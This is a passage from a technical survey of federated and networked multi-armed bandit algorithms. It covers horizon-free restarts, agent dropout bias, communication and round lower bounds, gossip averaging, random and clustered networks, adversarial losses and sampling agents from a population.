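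Shi and Shen report that their experiments, which include a separate test on film ratings, support the analysis. The simulations check the mathematics and how loose the constants are. They cannot show how the algorithm behaves when its assumptions fail, because the simulated agents satisfy all of them.

### When nobody knows the horizon

Fed1-UCB requires $T$ in advance because the width $B_p$ and the phase length both depend on it. An operator rarely knows how many decisions a base station will make before conditions change.

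A common remedy is to guess a horizon, run the algorithm until that time, and then restart with a larger guess. The guesses have to grow very fast. Besson and Kaufmann (2018), in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that doubling the guess each time preserves regret of order $\sqrt T$ but not of order $\log T$. With guesses of 2, 4, 8 and so on, there are about $\log T$ restarts, and each adds regret proportional to the logarithm of its horizon, so the total grows with $(\log T)^2$.

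Squaring the guessed horizon each time avoids this. With horizons of 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion, each run has twice the regret of the one before, so the last run accounts for most of the total. *Optimal Sequential Recommendations* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, states that such restarts multiply logarithmic regret by at most 4. For a million steps, the factor is about 3.

Restarts also undo part of the benefit of the schedule $\lceil\kappa\log T\rceil$. The first three horizons together fit only about one round, but the three agents in the example may need up to 80 rounds in each of the last two. A million steps could therefore take about 160 rounds instead of 80. The number of rounds is no longer bounded as $T$ grows, though it increases only with the number of restarts, which is of order $\log\log T$.

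Reddy, Karthik and Tan (2022), in *Almost Cost-Free Communication in Federated Best Arm Identification*, avoid the horizon by changing the goal. Their algorithm, FEDELIM, finds the common best arm and each agent's own best arm, and then stops. The user chooses an acceptable probability of error, $\delta$, instead of a horizon. After $n$ pulls of each arm by each agent, the width for the common mean is

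$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(8Kn^2/\delta)}{M\,n}}$$

for noise of size 1. The number of pulls $Mn$ appears in the same place as in Fed1-UCB, but $T$ does not appear at all.

The agents report after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on pulls, so waiting for the next report at most doubles the number of pulls an arm needs. Reddy and colleagues proved that, for small enough $\delta$, the total of pulls and message charges is at most three times the bound on pulls for a version that reports at every step. They tested FEDELIM on an example much like the one with arms A to D, in which three agents have different favourites and a fourth arm is second best for everyone. With a charge of 10 per number sent, the best fixed interval between reports was about 100 steps. FEDELIM's total was close to the total for that interval, although it was not given the charge or the gaps.

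Meeting the new goal does not guarantee low regret. If the agents play the arm FEDELIM returns for a million steps, an error probability of 1% and a gap of 0.1 could mean an expected loss of 1,000 per agent. This loss grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$ unless $\delta$ is set to about $1/T$, which again requires knowing $T$.

### Slow, missing and changing agents

Fed1-UCB also requires every agent to complete every phase on time. Shi and Shen assume full synchronisation and warn in their ethics statement that this assumption could cause the method to fail in practice.

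One slow agent can hold up the whole group, because the server cannot discard any arm until that agent's report arrives, and the other agents have to keep pulling arms in the meantime. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Bandits with Heterogeneous Agents*, proved that agents who make decisions at different rates can still achieve regret of the best possible order. But their model assumes that an arm has the same mean for every agent that can pull it, so a fast agent's results for that arm can be used in place of a slow one's. This does not work in the exact model, where only agent 3 can find out how arm D performs for agent 3.

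The server could instead accept unequal numbers of pulls. If agent $m$ has pulled an arm $n_m$ times, the average of the agents' averages still has the right expected value, and its variance is

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\sigma^2}{n_m}.$$

The agents with the fewest pulls contribute the most to this sum. If one of three agents pulls only a tenth as often as each of the others, the variance is four times what it would be if that agent pulled as often as they did. Pooling all the individual rewards would reduce the noise but give more weight to the agents with more pulls. In the four-arm example, A would rank above D if agent 1 supplied more than half of the pulls.

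Agents that drop out raise similar problems. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a deployed federated learning system in which 6% to 10% of devices dropped out on average, and the server typically started with 130% of the devices it needed. Spare devices help when one device can replace another, but not in the exact model, where a replacement has different means of its own and so changes the quantity the server is trying to estimate.

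When some agents don't report in a round, the server can average over those that do, dividing by the number present. Peng (2026), in *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits*, proved that this keeps the estimated gap between two arms correct on average if agents drop out at random. If the server instead divides by the total number of agents, $M$, when only a share $q$ report, the estimated gap is multiplied by $q$. In Peng's simulation with a true gap of 0.10, dividing by $M$ gave an estimate of 0.028 when 30% of the agents took part, while dividing by the number present kept the estimate above 0.09.

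Peng widens the confidence interval by $1/\sqrt q$, which accounts for the missing pulls but not for changes in which agents take part. When agent 3 is absent, A and D both average 0.6, however often the other two agents pull them. When agent 1 is absent, D averages 0.3 more than A. These changes in the gap average out only over many rounds, so the interval should be even wider when agents differ a lot.

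Dropouts that depend on an agent's preferences are worse, because they bias the estimate. Let $q_m$ be the probability that agent $m$ takes part in a round and $\bar q$ the average of these probabilities. Peng shows that the pooled estimate for arm $k$ is off, in the long run, by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_m(q_m,\,\mu_{k,m})}{\bar q},$$

where the covariance is over the agents in the group. Suppose agent 1 always reports and agents 2 and 3 each report 40% of the time. The estimate for A then tends to 0.63 instead of 0.5, above D's 0.6, and more data make the wrong answer look more certain. This can happen without any bad intent. *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning* (2024) points out that a device's memory and connection speed may go with its owner's social and economic position, so a system that leaves out slow devices may serve some groups worse.

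As long as the means do not change, the server can avoid this bias by keeping a separate average for each agent and weighting all agents equally, including those absent from the latest round. If three agents report 100%, 40% and 40% of the time, the variance is twice what it would be if they always reported. The method fails only for an agent that never reports or leaves before it has tried every surviving arm.

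When agents' own means change, old averages can be misleading. Peng's algorithm therefore tests all the arms again at regular intervals, with equal numbers of fresh pulls from every agent, and switches only if the new results show that another arm has become the common best. It does not react to changes at individual agents that cancel out in the average. Fed1-UCB, by contrast, never tries a discarded arm again.

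The common best arm can also change when agents join or leave, even if each agent's own means stay the same. If two more agents with agent 1's means joined the original three, A would average 0.66 and overtake D. *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) therefore measures regret at each step against the best arm for the agents present at that step. The group may not be able to infer a newcomer's means from the other agents' data, so it may have to start exploring again.

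## How much must be communicated, with a server or across a network

In every round of Fed1-UCB, each agent sends the server one number for each surviving arm. Agents that all face identical arms can use far fewer messages, but this is impossible in general when feedback is heterogeneous. Without a server, the agents' results also take time to spread.

### The price of heterogeneous feedback

Karpov and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Collaborative Best Arm Identification*, compared the two cases for groups that only want to identify the best arm, or the best few, by a deadline. They measure the benefit of working together by speedup, which Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, had defined formally. A single learner that could sample the common rewards directly would find the best arm with 99% probability after about

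$$H = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\Delta_k^2}$$

pulls, up to logarithmic factors. For the best arm itself, $\Delta_k$ here means its lead over the runner-up. If a group finishes in $T$ steps, its speedup is $H/T$, taken for the problem where this ratio is lowest. With $M$ agents it cannot exceed $M$. In the four-arm example $H$ is about 236, so three agents with full speedup would need about 79 steps, again up to constants and logarithms.

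Karpov and Zhang show that when all agents face identical arms, near-full speedup takes roughly $M + s$ words of communication, where $M$ is the number of agents, $s$ is the number of top arms to be found, and a word holds one number. The number of arms, $K$, affects this total only through logarithmic factors. In their paper, Karpov and Zhang write $K$ for the number of agents and $n$ for the number of arms.

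This method saves communication by dividing the arms among the agents, so that each tests only about $K/M$ of them. To discard the worse half of all arms, the agents need only a common cutoff, which the server finds by repeatedly asking each agent for the median of its results and a count. The agents then discard arms without reporting which ones. When few arms are left, they report the remaining arms, and the server divides the remaining pulls among them. In a test with ten agents and 588 films, this method used a twentieth of the communication of an earlier one, but needed 1.3 times as many steps to bring the error probability down to 1%.

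Agents with heterogeneous feedback cannot divide the arms among themselves, because an arm's common mean depends on every agent's own mean for it. In Karpov and Zhang's algorithm for this case, all agents pull and report on all surviving arms, using at most about $MK\log K$ words of communication. They also prove that any algorithm needs on the order of $MK$ bits to identify the common best arm. This bound holds however long the algorithm runs, even if every agent already knows its own means exactly.

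The proof starts from a problem in which each agent holds a list of $K$ zeros and ones, and the group must decide whether some position has a one on every list. Braverman and colleagues proved in 2013 that any method that is correct with 99% probability must communicate on the order of $MK$ bits. Karpov and Zhang turn the lists into a bandit problem with one arm per position and an extra arm. An agent's own mean for arm $k$ is 2/3 if its list has a one in position $k$ and 1/3 if it has a zero. The extra arm has the same mean for every agent, which can be set at $2/3 - 1/(6M)$.

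If every list has a one in position $k$, arm $k$ has a common mean of 2/3 and beats the extra arm. A single zero pulls its common mean down to at most $2/3 - 1/(3M)$, below the extra arm. With three agents, the three values are 0.667, 0.611 and 0.556. The extra arm is therefore the common best exactly when no position has a one on every list, so naming the best arm also solves the list problem. (The printed proof gives the extra arm a mean close to 1, which would make it the best arm in every case. Any value between the other two repairs the slip.)

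This bound is for the worst case, in which one agent that differs from the rest can change the answer. A large group with a clear winner can need much less communication. Suppose each of a million phones has its own mean reward, between 0 and 1, for each of four channels, and the best channel's average across all phones is 0.1 above the next best. If each phone's means are already known locally, the server could sample about 1,300 phones at random and identify the best channel with 99% probability. The phones would send about 5,000 numbers in total instead of four million.

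### Why rounds also become more expensive

Starting a round can cost more than the data sent in it. *Near-Optimal Collaborative Learning in Bandits* (2022) accordingly charges one unit per round, however much the agents and the server send. In this respect too, heterogeneous feedback is more expensive, as Karpov and Zhang showed in *Parallel Best Arm Identification in Heterogeneous Environments* (2022). With $R$ rounds, a group can find the common best arm with 99% probability in a time of order

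$$\frac{H\,K^{1/R}}{M}.$$

Limiting the number of rounds thus multiplies the time by $K^{1/R}$. For a thousand arms, the factors are:

| Rounds | Factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 |

A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm running in a given time can reduce the number of rounds by more than a constant factor. Near-full speedup therefore takes at least about $\log K/\log\log K$ rounds. But with the theorem's constants, the lower bound applies only to problems with more than $10^{49}$ arms, so it describes how the number of rounds must grow and sets no minimum for a system of ordinary size.

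When arms are identical across agents, the number of rounds depends on the number of agents $M$ instead. Tao and colleagues proved that $R$ rounds give a speedup of about $M^{(R-1)/R}$, and that about $\log M$ rounds are enough for near-full speedup. Ten agents could search a million arms in a few rounds, because each can discard poor arms on its own between rounds. With heterogeneous feedback, an agent does not know which arms are poor for the group until it hears from the others.

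Karpov and Zhang illustrate this with two agents, Alice and Bob. In a simplified version of their construction, the common mean of an arm is

$$\frac12 + \frac{X_1}{4} + \frac{X_2}{16} + \frac{X_3}{64} + \dots,$$

where each $X$ is 0 or 1. Alice's own means depend only on $X_1, X_3$ and so on, and Bob's only on $X_2, X_4$ and so on. Alice can soon discard the arms with $X_1 = 0$. Bob has no information about $X_1$, so he cannot tell which arms deserve the many pulls that it takes to read $X_2$. Once Alice has told him, he can discard arms in turn, and she then needs his list before she can usefully go on to $X_3$. Both can learn a little about later terms in advance, and the hard part of the proof is to show that this lets them skip only a few levels per round.

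### Reporting less and less often

Agents can pull arms many times while communicating in only a few rounds. FEDELIM, an algorithm by Reddy and colleagues, doubles the time between reports and uses the same pulls to search for both the common best arm and each agent's own best arm. The server keeps a list of arms that could still be the common best, and each agent keeps a list of arms that could still be its own best. At every step, an agent pulls each arm on either list.

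An agent shortens its own list without any messages. After $n$ pulls of each arm, it uses the width

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(8KMn^2/\delta)}{n}},$$

which is larger than the server's, because the server draws on everyone's pulls.

The two searches can therefore end at very different times. Ignoring a factor that is roughly the same for both, an agent needs about $1/\Delta_{k,m}^2$ pulls to tell whether an arm is its own best, where $\Delta_{k,m}$ is the gap between the arm's mean for that agent and the mean of the agent's best arm. The group needs about $1/(M\Delta_k^2)$ pulls from each agent. In the four-arm example, agent 1 can tell after 11 units of pulls that A is better for it than D, but it has to continue to 33 so that the group can rank the same two arms. Agent 3 needs 100 units to choose between C and D for itself, because the gap is 0.1 and nobody else's results help, so it continues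 alone long after the last message to the server.

If arm $k$ takes $T_k$ pulls per agent to settle, the agents together send about

$$M\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log_2 T_k$$

numbers. An arm that takes 10,000 pulls thus requires about 14 numbers from each agent, while the bound of Karpov and Zhang already implies roughly one bit per arm and agent in the worst case. Messages that grow with $\log T_k$ eventually cost little beside pulls that grow with $T_k$, whatever the price per number. With reports at a fixed interval of $I$ steps, a price of $C$ per number multiplies the total cost by about $1 + C/I$. Lengthening the interval reduces this factor but makes agents wait longer than necessary, and the best compromise depends on the unknown gaps.

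Reddy and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of pulls, but for the common best arm it is a factor of $M$ below their upper bound. Their argument changes one agent's mean at a time. Changing every agent's mean at once, as in the argument for Fed1-UCB, shows that the group needs on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\Delta_k^2$ pulls in total, which matches the upper bound up to constants and smaller logarithms.

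In a larger test, Reddy and colleagues used two million film ratings, with 38 countries as agents and 20 genres as arms. With a communication cost of 10 per number sent, FEDELIM had a lower total cost than communicating at any of the fixed intervals they tried. The countries are where the films were produced, so the test does not show how audiences in different countries disagree. They also counted numbers sent rather than bits, and left open how coarsely agents could round their averages.

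### Averaging without a server

Gossip_UCB, the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues for networks without a server, gives each agent $m$ two numbers for every arm: its own average $\hat\mu_{k,m}$, and a running estimate $z_{k,m}$ of the common mean. Both begin as the result of the agent's first pull. Each step then runs as follows:

1. Each agent compares its number of pulls of every arm with the highest number that it has heard of from its neighbours. If it is more than $M$ pulls behind on some arms, it pulls one of those at random.
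2. Otherwise it pulls the arm with the highest sum of running estimate and confidence term.
3. It updates its own average with the result.
4. One pair of neighbours, $m$ and $j$, exchange their running estimates. Agent $m$ sets
$$z_{k,m}(t) = \frac{z_{k,m}(t-1)+z_{k,j}(t-1)}{2} + \hat\mu_{k,m}(t) - \hat\mu_{k,m}(t-1),$$
and agent $j$ does the same with the roles reversed. All other agents keep their previous estimate and add only the change in their own average.

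Suppose the three agents in the four-arm example start with estimates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 for arm A. If agents 1 and 2 exchange estimates and average them, the three estimates become 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. If agents 2 and 3 then do the same, they become 0.6, 0.45 and 0.45, and further exchanges bring them all close to 0.5. If a new pull lowers agent 1's own average by 0.03, agent 1 also lowers its running estimate by 0.03, and later exchanges spread the correction to the other agents.

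This works because an exchange never changes the sum of the agents' running estimates, and a new result changes that sum by the same amount as it changes the sum of their own averages. The mean of the running estimates therefore always equals the value a server would have calculated. The only remaining problem is that the agents' individual estimates differ from this mean.

How fast the differences disappear depends on the network. Averaging a pair $(i,j)$ multiplies the list of all estimates by the matrix $I - \frac12(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. If each link is equally likely to be used, the average of these matrices over the set of links $E$ is the gossip matrix

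$$W = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\left(I - \tfrac12(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top\right).$$

Its largest eigenvalue is 1 and belongs to complete agreement, which further averaging leaves unchanged. Its second-largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, is below 1 whenever the network is connected. The expected error from initial disagreement is at most $\sqrt M\,\lambda_2^t$ after $t$ steps. The number of steps that it takes to halve this error varies enormously:

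| Network | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair linked | 6 | 68 |
| Ring | 36 | 35,000 |

Part of the increase arises because only one pair in the whole network exchanges estimates at each step.

### What Gossip_UCB guarantees

The confidence term in Gossip_UCB is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2M\log t}{n_{k,m}(t)}} + \frac{64}{M^{17}},$$

where $n_{k,m}(t)$ is the number of times agent $m$ has pulled arm $k$. The small second part covers disagreement that the exchanges have not yet removed. An agent can use its own count because the catch-up rule keeps the counts close together. Once an agent has pulled an arm $(3K+1)M$ times, no other agent has pulled it more than twice as often.

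The number of agents, $M$, is in the numerator, while in Fed1-UCB it is in the denominator. With perfect mixing, each of the group's $Mn$ results for an arm would have weight $1/(Mn)$ in an agent's estimate, and the variance would be proportional to $1/(Mn)$. Zhu and colleagues prove only that each weight is below $1/n$, which gives a variance bound proportional to $M/n$. The algorithm chooses arms using a confidence width based on this conservative bound, so the agents actually explore more than they would with a server.

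The resulting bound on the regret of a single agent is

$$R_m(T) < \sum_{k:\,\Delta_k>0}\Delta_k\left(\max\left\{\frac{2M\log T}{\left(\frac12\Delta_k - 64/M^{17}\right)^2},\; L,\; (3K+1)M\right\} + c\right),$$

where $L$ and $c$ depend on the network and the number of agents but not on $T$. For arm A and a million steps, it allows each of three agents about 33,000 pulls, compared with 11,000 under Fed1-UCB. For thirty agents, it allows each of them 330,000 instead of 1,100. With a hundred agents, the allowance is larger than the million steps available, so the bound says nothing.

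The bound proved by Zhu and colleagues depends on the network through $L$, the number of pulls of each arm after which mixing is good enough for the proof. With a hundred agents, $L$ is about 12,000 if every pair is linked and about ten million on a ring. They leave open whether the bound has to depend on the number of agents and the network in this way.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the method on US hospital records of diabetes patients, divided among three simulated hospitals, with five groups of treatments as arms. A treatment counted as a success if the patient returned to hospital after more than 30 days, and as a failure if the patient returned sooner or had no record of returning. They defend this by arguing that diabetes is chronic and that missing records often reflect transfers, but it means that a patient who recovered well and stayed away counted as a failure. The test shows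 that the algorithm runs on real records but provides little evidence about the treatments. Most of the experiments concern Fed_UCB, a version that adds noise to protect individual results.

Gossip_UCB also communicates more than its one exchange per step, because every agent has to read all its neighbours' pull counts at every step. These messages never stop, so if each round of communication added a fixed loss, as in Shi and Shen, the total communication loss would grow in proportion to $T$ and soon exceed the loss from exploration.

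### Networks whose links come and go

Links between phones or sensors may fail from one moment to the next. A simple model of this is the Erdős–Rényi network, in which each pair of agents is linked independently with probability $p$ at every step. In 2023, Xu and Klabjan obtained regret of order $\log T$ for this model, but only if $p$ was high enough for the whole network to be connected at practically every step. For thirty agents and a million steps, each link must work more than 90% of the time, and this requirement approaches 100% as $T$ grows.

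Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Multi-Agent Bandits Over Erdős-Rényi Random Networks*, removed this condition. They assume a fixed connected network of possible links, each of which works with probability $p$ at any step. This probability can be arbitrarily small, and the working links need not connect the group at any particular moment, as long as results get through eventually.

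Their algorithm, Gossip Successive Elimination, combines the running estimates of Gossip_UCB with elimination. Each agent pulls the surviving arm that it has pulled least, averages estimates with whichever neighbours it can reach, and discards any arm that it or one of those neighbours has ruled out. Since all agents work through their lists evenly, none of them falls far behind on an arm that is still in play. The confidence term has two parts, roughly

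$$\sqrt{\frac{4\log T}{M\,n}} + \frac{4(\sqrt M+\tau)}{n}, \qquad \tau \approx \frac{2M\log T}{p\,\lambda},$$

after an initial period. The noise part now has $M$ in the denominator, as with a server. The other part covers disagreement between agents and shrinks faster as $n$ grows. The quantity $\lambda$ is the algebraic connectivity of the network of possible links. To calculate it, one forms the matrix with each agent's number of links on the diagonal and $-1$ for every linked pair, called the Laplacian, and takes its second-smallest eigenvalue. It is $M$ if every pair is linked, of order $1/M$ on a square grid and of order $1/M^2$ on a ring.

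The group's total regret is then at most of order

$$\sum_{k:\,\Delta_k>0}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_k} + \frac{M^2\log T}{p\,\lambda} + \frac{KM^2\log(MT)}{p}.$$

The lemma behind this theorem counts the middle term once for every inferior arm, so the theorem's middle term should probably have a factor of $K$ as well. The sum at the front is what a single learner with access to all the results would lose, and Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on its order. The other terms are the additional loss from learning over a network. They do not depend on the gaps between arms, so they matter least when the arms are hard to tell apart.

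If every pair of thirty agents is linked half the time, arm A adds at most about 1,300 to each agent's regret over a million steps, compared with 33,000 under Gossip_UCB. The comparison is not quite fair, because about 218 pairs exchange estimates at each step, while only one pair does under Gossip_UCB. If the link probability $p$ were so low that only one pair exchanged estimates per step on average, the network terms would be of order $KM^3\log T$. The bound would then be lower than Gossip_UCB's only for gaps smaller than about $1/M$.

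Nobody has shown that the network terms have to be this large. Liu and colleagues argue informally that information on a ring takes about $M/p$ steps to reach everyone, which should add on the order of $M^2/p$ to the group's regret. Their upper bound for a ring, however, grows at least as fast as $M^4\log T/p$.

In simulations with 16 agents and links that worked 90% of the time, their algorithm had lower regret than Xu and Klabjan's. But the simulated agents differed only in how strongly they responded. They all ranked the five arms in the same order, so each agent's best arm was also the common best, and an agent could have found it without any messages. The new algorithm also did better in a second comparison, in which 20 real users rated films of five genres. This comparison is better evidence for groups whose members disagree.

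### Clusters and hubs

Real networks are usually less uniform than this. In *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits on Stochastic Block Models*, Xu, Shan and colleagues (2025) assume that the agents belong to $C$ clusters. Agents in the same cluster have the same local mean for each arm, and the probability of a link between two agents depends only on their clusters. The model ranges from one cluster, where each arm has the same mean for all agents, to $M$ clusters, where all agents may differ, as in the exact model.

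Agents first average results within their cluster and then combine the cluster averages. If each of the three agents in the four-arm example were replaced by a cluster of a hundred agents with the same means, the group would need only three reliable averages for each arm instead of 300. Xu and colleagues prove that the total regret grows in proportion to $C\log T$, and that the required probability of links between clusters stays below 1 however large $T$ becomes. Fewer links have to work because one member can communicate on behalf of its whole cluster, though some of the results assume that agents within a cluster can always reach one another.

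The guarantee is for clusters of equal size. For unequal clusters, Xu and colleagues propose using the size of the smallest, so a single agent unlike all the others would remove most of the benefit. They call $C/M$ the degree of heterogeneity, but it does not measure how much the clusters' means differ. Agents that do not know their clusters must infer them from links and rewards, which requires further assumptions.

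*Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit with Fully Heavy-tailed Dynamics* (Wang and Xu, 2025) studies networks in which most agents have few links at any time and a few hubs have very many. Each agent has a fixed weight, and the probability of a link between two agents is proportional to the product of their weights, capped at 1. The share of agents whose weight exceeds $x$ falls roughly as $x^{-\alpha}$, for some $\alpha > 1$. Rewards may have infinite variance, which makes ordinary averages unreliable. For identical arms, the agents therefore divide the results into batches, average each batch and take the median of the averages.

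Wang and Xu prove that a message is very likely to reach every agent within a number of steps of order $(\log M)^2$, even though the average number of links per agent does not grow with the group. On a ring, the number of steps would be proportional to $M$. Their regret bound is of order $M\log T$ for heterogeneous feedback and nearly $M^{1-1/\alpha}\log T$ for identical arms. With a thousand agents and $\alpha = 1.5$, the second bound has a factor of 10 where the first has 1,000. A hub can reduce noise by pooling the results of many interchangeable agents, but when agents differ it can only pass on their results quickly. The method for identical arms also has agents forward individual rewards, which federated systems are meant to avoid.

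### When an adversary sets the rewards

All of these algorithms rely on the arms' means staying fixed. Yi and Vojnovic instead study a model in which an adversary chooses all losses in advance, between 0 and 1, knowing the algorithm but not the agents' random choices. As before, each agent sees only its own loss but is scored on the group's average loss for the arm it pulls. Its regret is its total score minus that of the best single arm in hindsight.

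Elimination is useless here, because an arm that has been bad for everyone so far may be the best from now on. The algorithm FedExp3 therefore keeps every arm in play and chooses at random. Each agent holds an estimate $z_k$ of the total loss of every arm, averaged over the group. At each step it does the following:

1. With a small probability $\gamma$, it picks an arm uniformly at random. Otherwise it picks arm $k$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\eta z_k}$, so arms with low estimated losses are more likely. The number $\eta$ controls how strongly it favours them.
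2. It divides the loss it observes by the total probability with which it picked that arm. A loss of 0.5 from an arm with a probability of 0.1 counts as 5, and all other arms count as 0. On average over the random choice, these numbers equal the agent's true losses.
3. It replaces its estimates with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours', and adds the new numbers.

Agents exchange only these accumulated estimates, not the arms they chose or the losses they saw. This answered the open question of whether a group could keep regret growing more slowly than $T$ without sharing that data.

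Division by a small probability can produce very large numbers, which take time to spread and leave the agents far apart. Uniform exploration limits this, because no probability falls below $\gamma/K$. But exploration itself costs up to about $\gamma T$. With the best choice of $\eta$, the loss from disagreement is of order $K^2\log K/\gamma^2$, multiplied by a factor for the network. The two are equal when $\gamma$ is of order $T^{-1/3}$, which leads to the bound of Yi and Vojnovic on each agent's regret, up to logarithmic factors:

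$$\frac{K^{2/3}\,T^{2/3}}{(1-\sigma_2)^{1/3}}.$$

Here $\sigma_2$ is the second-largest singular value of the matrix of averaging weights. Like $\lambda_2$, it approaches 1 in poorly connected networks.

Yi and Vojnovic also prove that for any algorithm there is a network, a set of losses and an agent whose regret is at least of order

$$\left(\frac{1+d_{\max}}{\lambda}\right)^{1/4}\sqrt{T\log K},$$

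where $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has and $\lambda$ is again the algebraic connectivity. The proof places two groups of agents far apart in the network and gives nonzero losses only to one of them. Agents in the other group see nothing but zeros, so everything useful reaches them with a delay of $d$ steps, where $d$ is the distance. Delay multiplies the unavoidable regret by $\sqrt d$. This is true even if each agent sees its losses for all arms at every step. If it sees only the loss of the arm it pulled, another lower bound applies as well, of order $\sqrt{KT/(1+d_m)}$ for an agent with $d_m$ neighbours.

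The group's regret can grow logarithmically when the means are fixed, but against an adversary it must grow at least on the order of $\sqrt T$, as it must for a single learner. For a million steps, $\log T$ is about 14, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000. The further increase to $T^{2/3}$ may only reflect the algorithm or its analysis, since no known lower bound is that high. The agents also have to keep exploring and exchanging estimates throughout, whereas a group with fixed means and a server can stop sending messages once one arm is left.

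## When the agents are a sample from a larger population

Fed1-UCB finds the best arm for the agents who take part, which suits a few hospitals choosing a treatment for their own patients. But a base station will also serve phones that enter the cell next week, and a recommender system must predict what new customers will like. In these cases, the participating agents are only a sample, and the goal is to find the arm with the highest average reward over the whole population they come from. Shi and Shen call this the approximate model.

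### A target outside the group

In the exact model, new agents can change which arm is best. For example, adding two more agents like agent 1 puts A ahead of D. In the approximate model, new agents change the server's estimate but not the quantity being estimated.

Demirel, Yildirim and Tekin (2022), in *Federated Multi-Armed Bandits Under Byzantine Attacks*, write the model as a sum. When agent $m$ pulls arm $k$ at step $t$, it sees

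$$X_{k,m}(t) = \mu_k + \xi_{k,m} + \zeta_m(t).$$

Agent $m$'s own mean for arm $k$ is $\mu_{k,m} = \mu_k + \xi_{k,m}$. The deviation $\xi_{k,m}$ averages zero over the population and has size $\sigma_c$, the between-agent spread. This deviation stays fixed for as long as the agent takes part, while the noise $\zeta$, of size $\sigma$, changes with every pull. The server is given $\sigma$ and $\sigma_c$ but none of the means.

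Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 in the four-arm example represent three types that are equally common in a large population. The common means are unchanged, so D is still the common best arm. The server recruits agents at random and, for simplicity, learns each agent's own means perfectly.

A single recruit always points to the wrong arm, because D is nobody's own best arm. In a larger sample, each type's share of the recruits acts like the weights discussed earlier, so A, B or C beats D if its type makes up more than 1/2, 2/3 or 5/6 of the sample. With three recruits there are 27 equally likely combinations of types, and nine of them put another arm ahead of D. (In six others, B ties with D.)

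| Agents sampled | Chance of a misleading sample | Expected loss over a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 133,000 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 148,000 |
| 30 | 0.019 | 57,000 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 2,000 |

The last column gives the total loss of all sampled agents if they always pull the arm with the highest average in the sample, with ties going to D. Increasing the sample from three agents to nine more than halves the chance of choosing the wrong arm but raises the expected loss, because three times as many agents pull the wrong arm when the choice is wrong. For any fixed number of agents, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, even though the agents have nothing left to learn about their own rewards.

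### Pulls and agents reduce different errors

In practice the server also has to estimate each agent's own means from noisy pulls. If $M$ agents each pull arm $k$ $n$ times, the variance of the server's estimate around the population mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{Mn} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{M}.$$

More pulls per agent reduce the noise but not the chance that the sample of agents is unrepresentative. With three agents, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\sigma_c = 0.3$, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.34 after one pull each and 0.176 after a hundred pulls each, and it can never fall below 0.173. Three hundred agents pulling the arm once each would use the same total of three hundred pulls, but the standard deviation would be 0.034.

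Researchers in federated learning have measured both errors. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, compared a model's accuracy on new data from clients who took part in training with its accuracy on data from clients who did not. They call the difference the participation gap. Across six image classification and text prediction tasks, it ranged from 0.3 to 3 percentage points. It was largest on CIFAR-100, a set of images in a hundred categories, where accuracy was 57.2% for participants and 54.2% for others. The gap was about as large when they trained on all the participants' data in one place, so it comes from the choice of clients and not from federated training itself.

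In another test, on handwritten digits, Yuan and colleagues held the total amount of training data fixed while varying how many clients it came from, from 5% of clients contributing 128 examples each to 80% contributing 8 each. Accuracy was higher when the data came from more clients, both for clients that took part in training and for those that didn't. A bandit has only $K$ arms, so it can adapt far less than a neural network to the particular clients it has seen. But having many agents is still better than having many pulls, for the same reason.

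Federated learning theory separates the errors in a similar way. Wang, Long and Mao (2025), in *Generalization in Federated Learning*, study algorithms with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. With $M$ clients drawn independently from a population and $n$ examples per client, their bound on the difference between training error and error on new clients has a term of order $1/\sqrt M$ from sampling clients and another of order $1/\sqrt n$. More examples per client do not change the first term.

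If recruiting agents were free, each should pull an arm only once. But agents have to report, and reports are costly. Suppose each pull of arm $k$ adds $\Delta_k$ to the regret and each agent sends one report at a price of $C$. To bring the variance down to $v$, the group needs $M = (\sigma_c^2 + \sigma^2/n)/v$ agents, who together lose $M(n\Delta_k + C)$. This is smallest when

$$n = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_c}\sqrt{\frac{C}{\Delta_k}}.$$

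With $\sigma = 0.5$, $\sigma_c = 0.3$, a gap of 0.1 and $C = 1$, each agent should pull the arm about five times. If the spread $\sigma_c$ and the gap are both 0.02, each agent should pull it about 177 times, because the agents are so alike that more pulls reduce the noise more efficiently than more agents.

### How many agents are enough

Theorem 1 of Shi and Shen states how large the sample must be for its best arm to be the common best with high probability. The number of agents must be of order

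$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\Delta_{\min}^2}\log(KT),$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is again the smallest gap.

To see why this is enough, suppose the server knows the sampled agents' own means exactly. An inferior arm $k$ can overtake the common best arm only if the agents' deviations favour it by at least $\Delta_k$ on average. For one agent, the difference between two deviations has size at most $2\sigma_c$, even if they are correlated. Averaging over $M$ independent agents reduces this to $2\sigma_c/\sqrt M$. If the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the probability that arm $k$ overtakes is at most

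$$\exp\left(-\frac{M\Delta_k^2}{8\sigma_c^2}\right).$$

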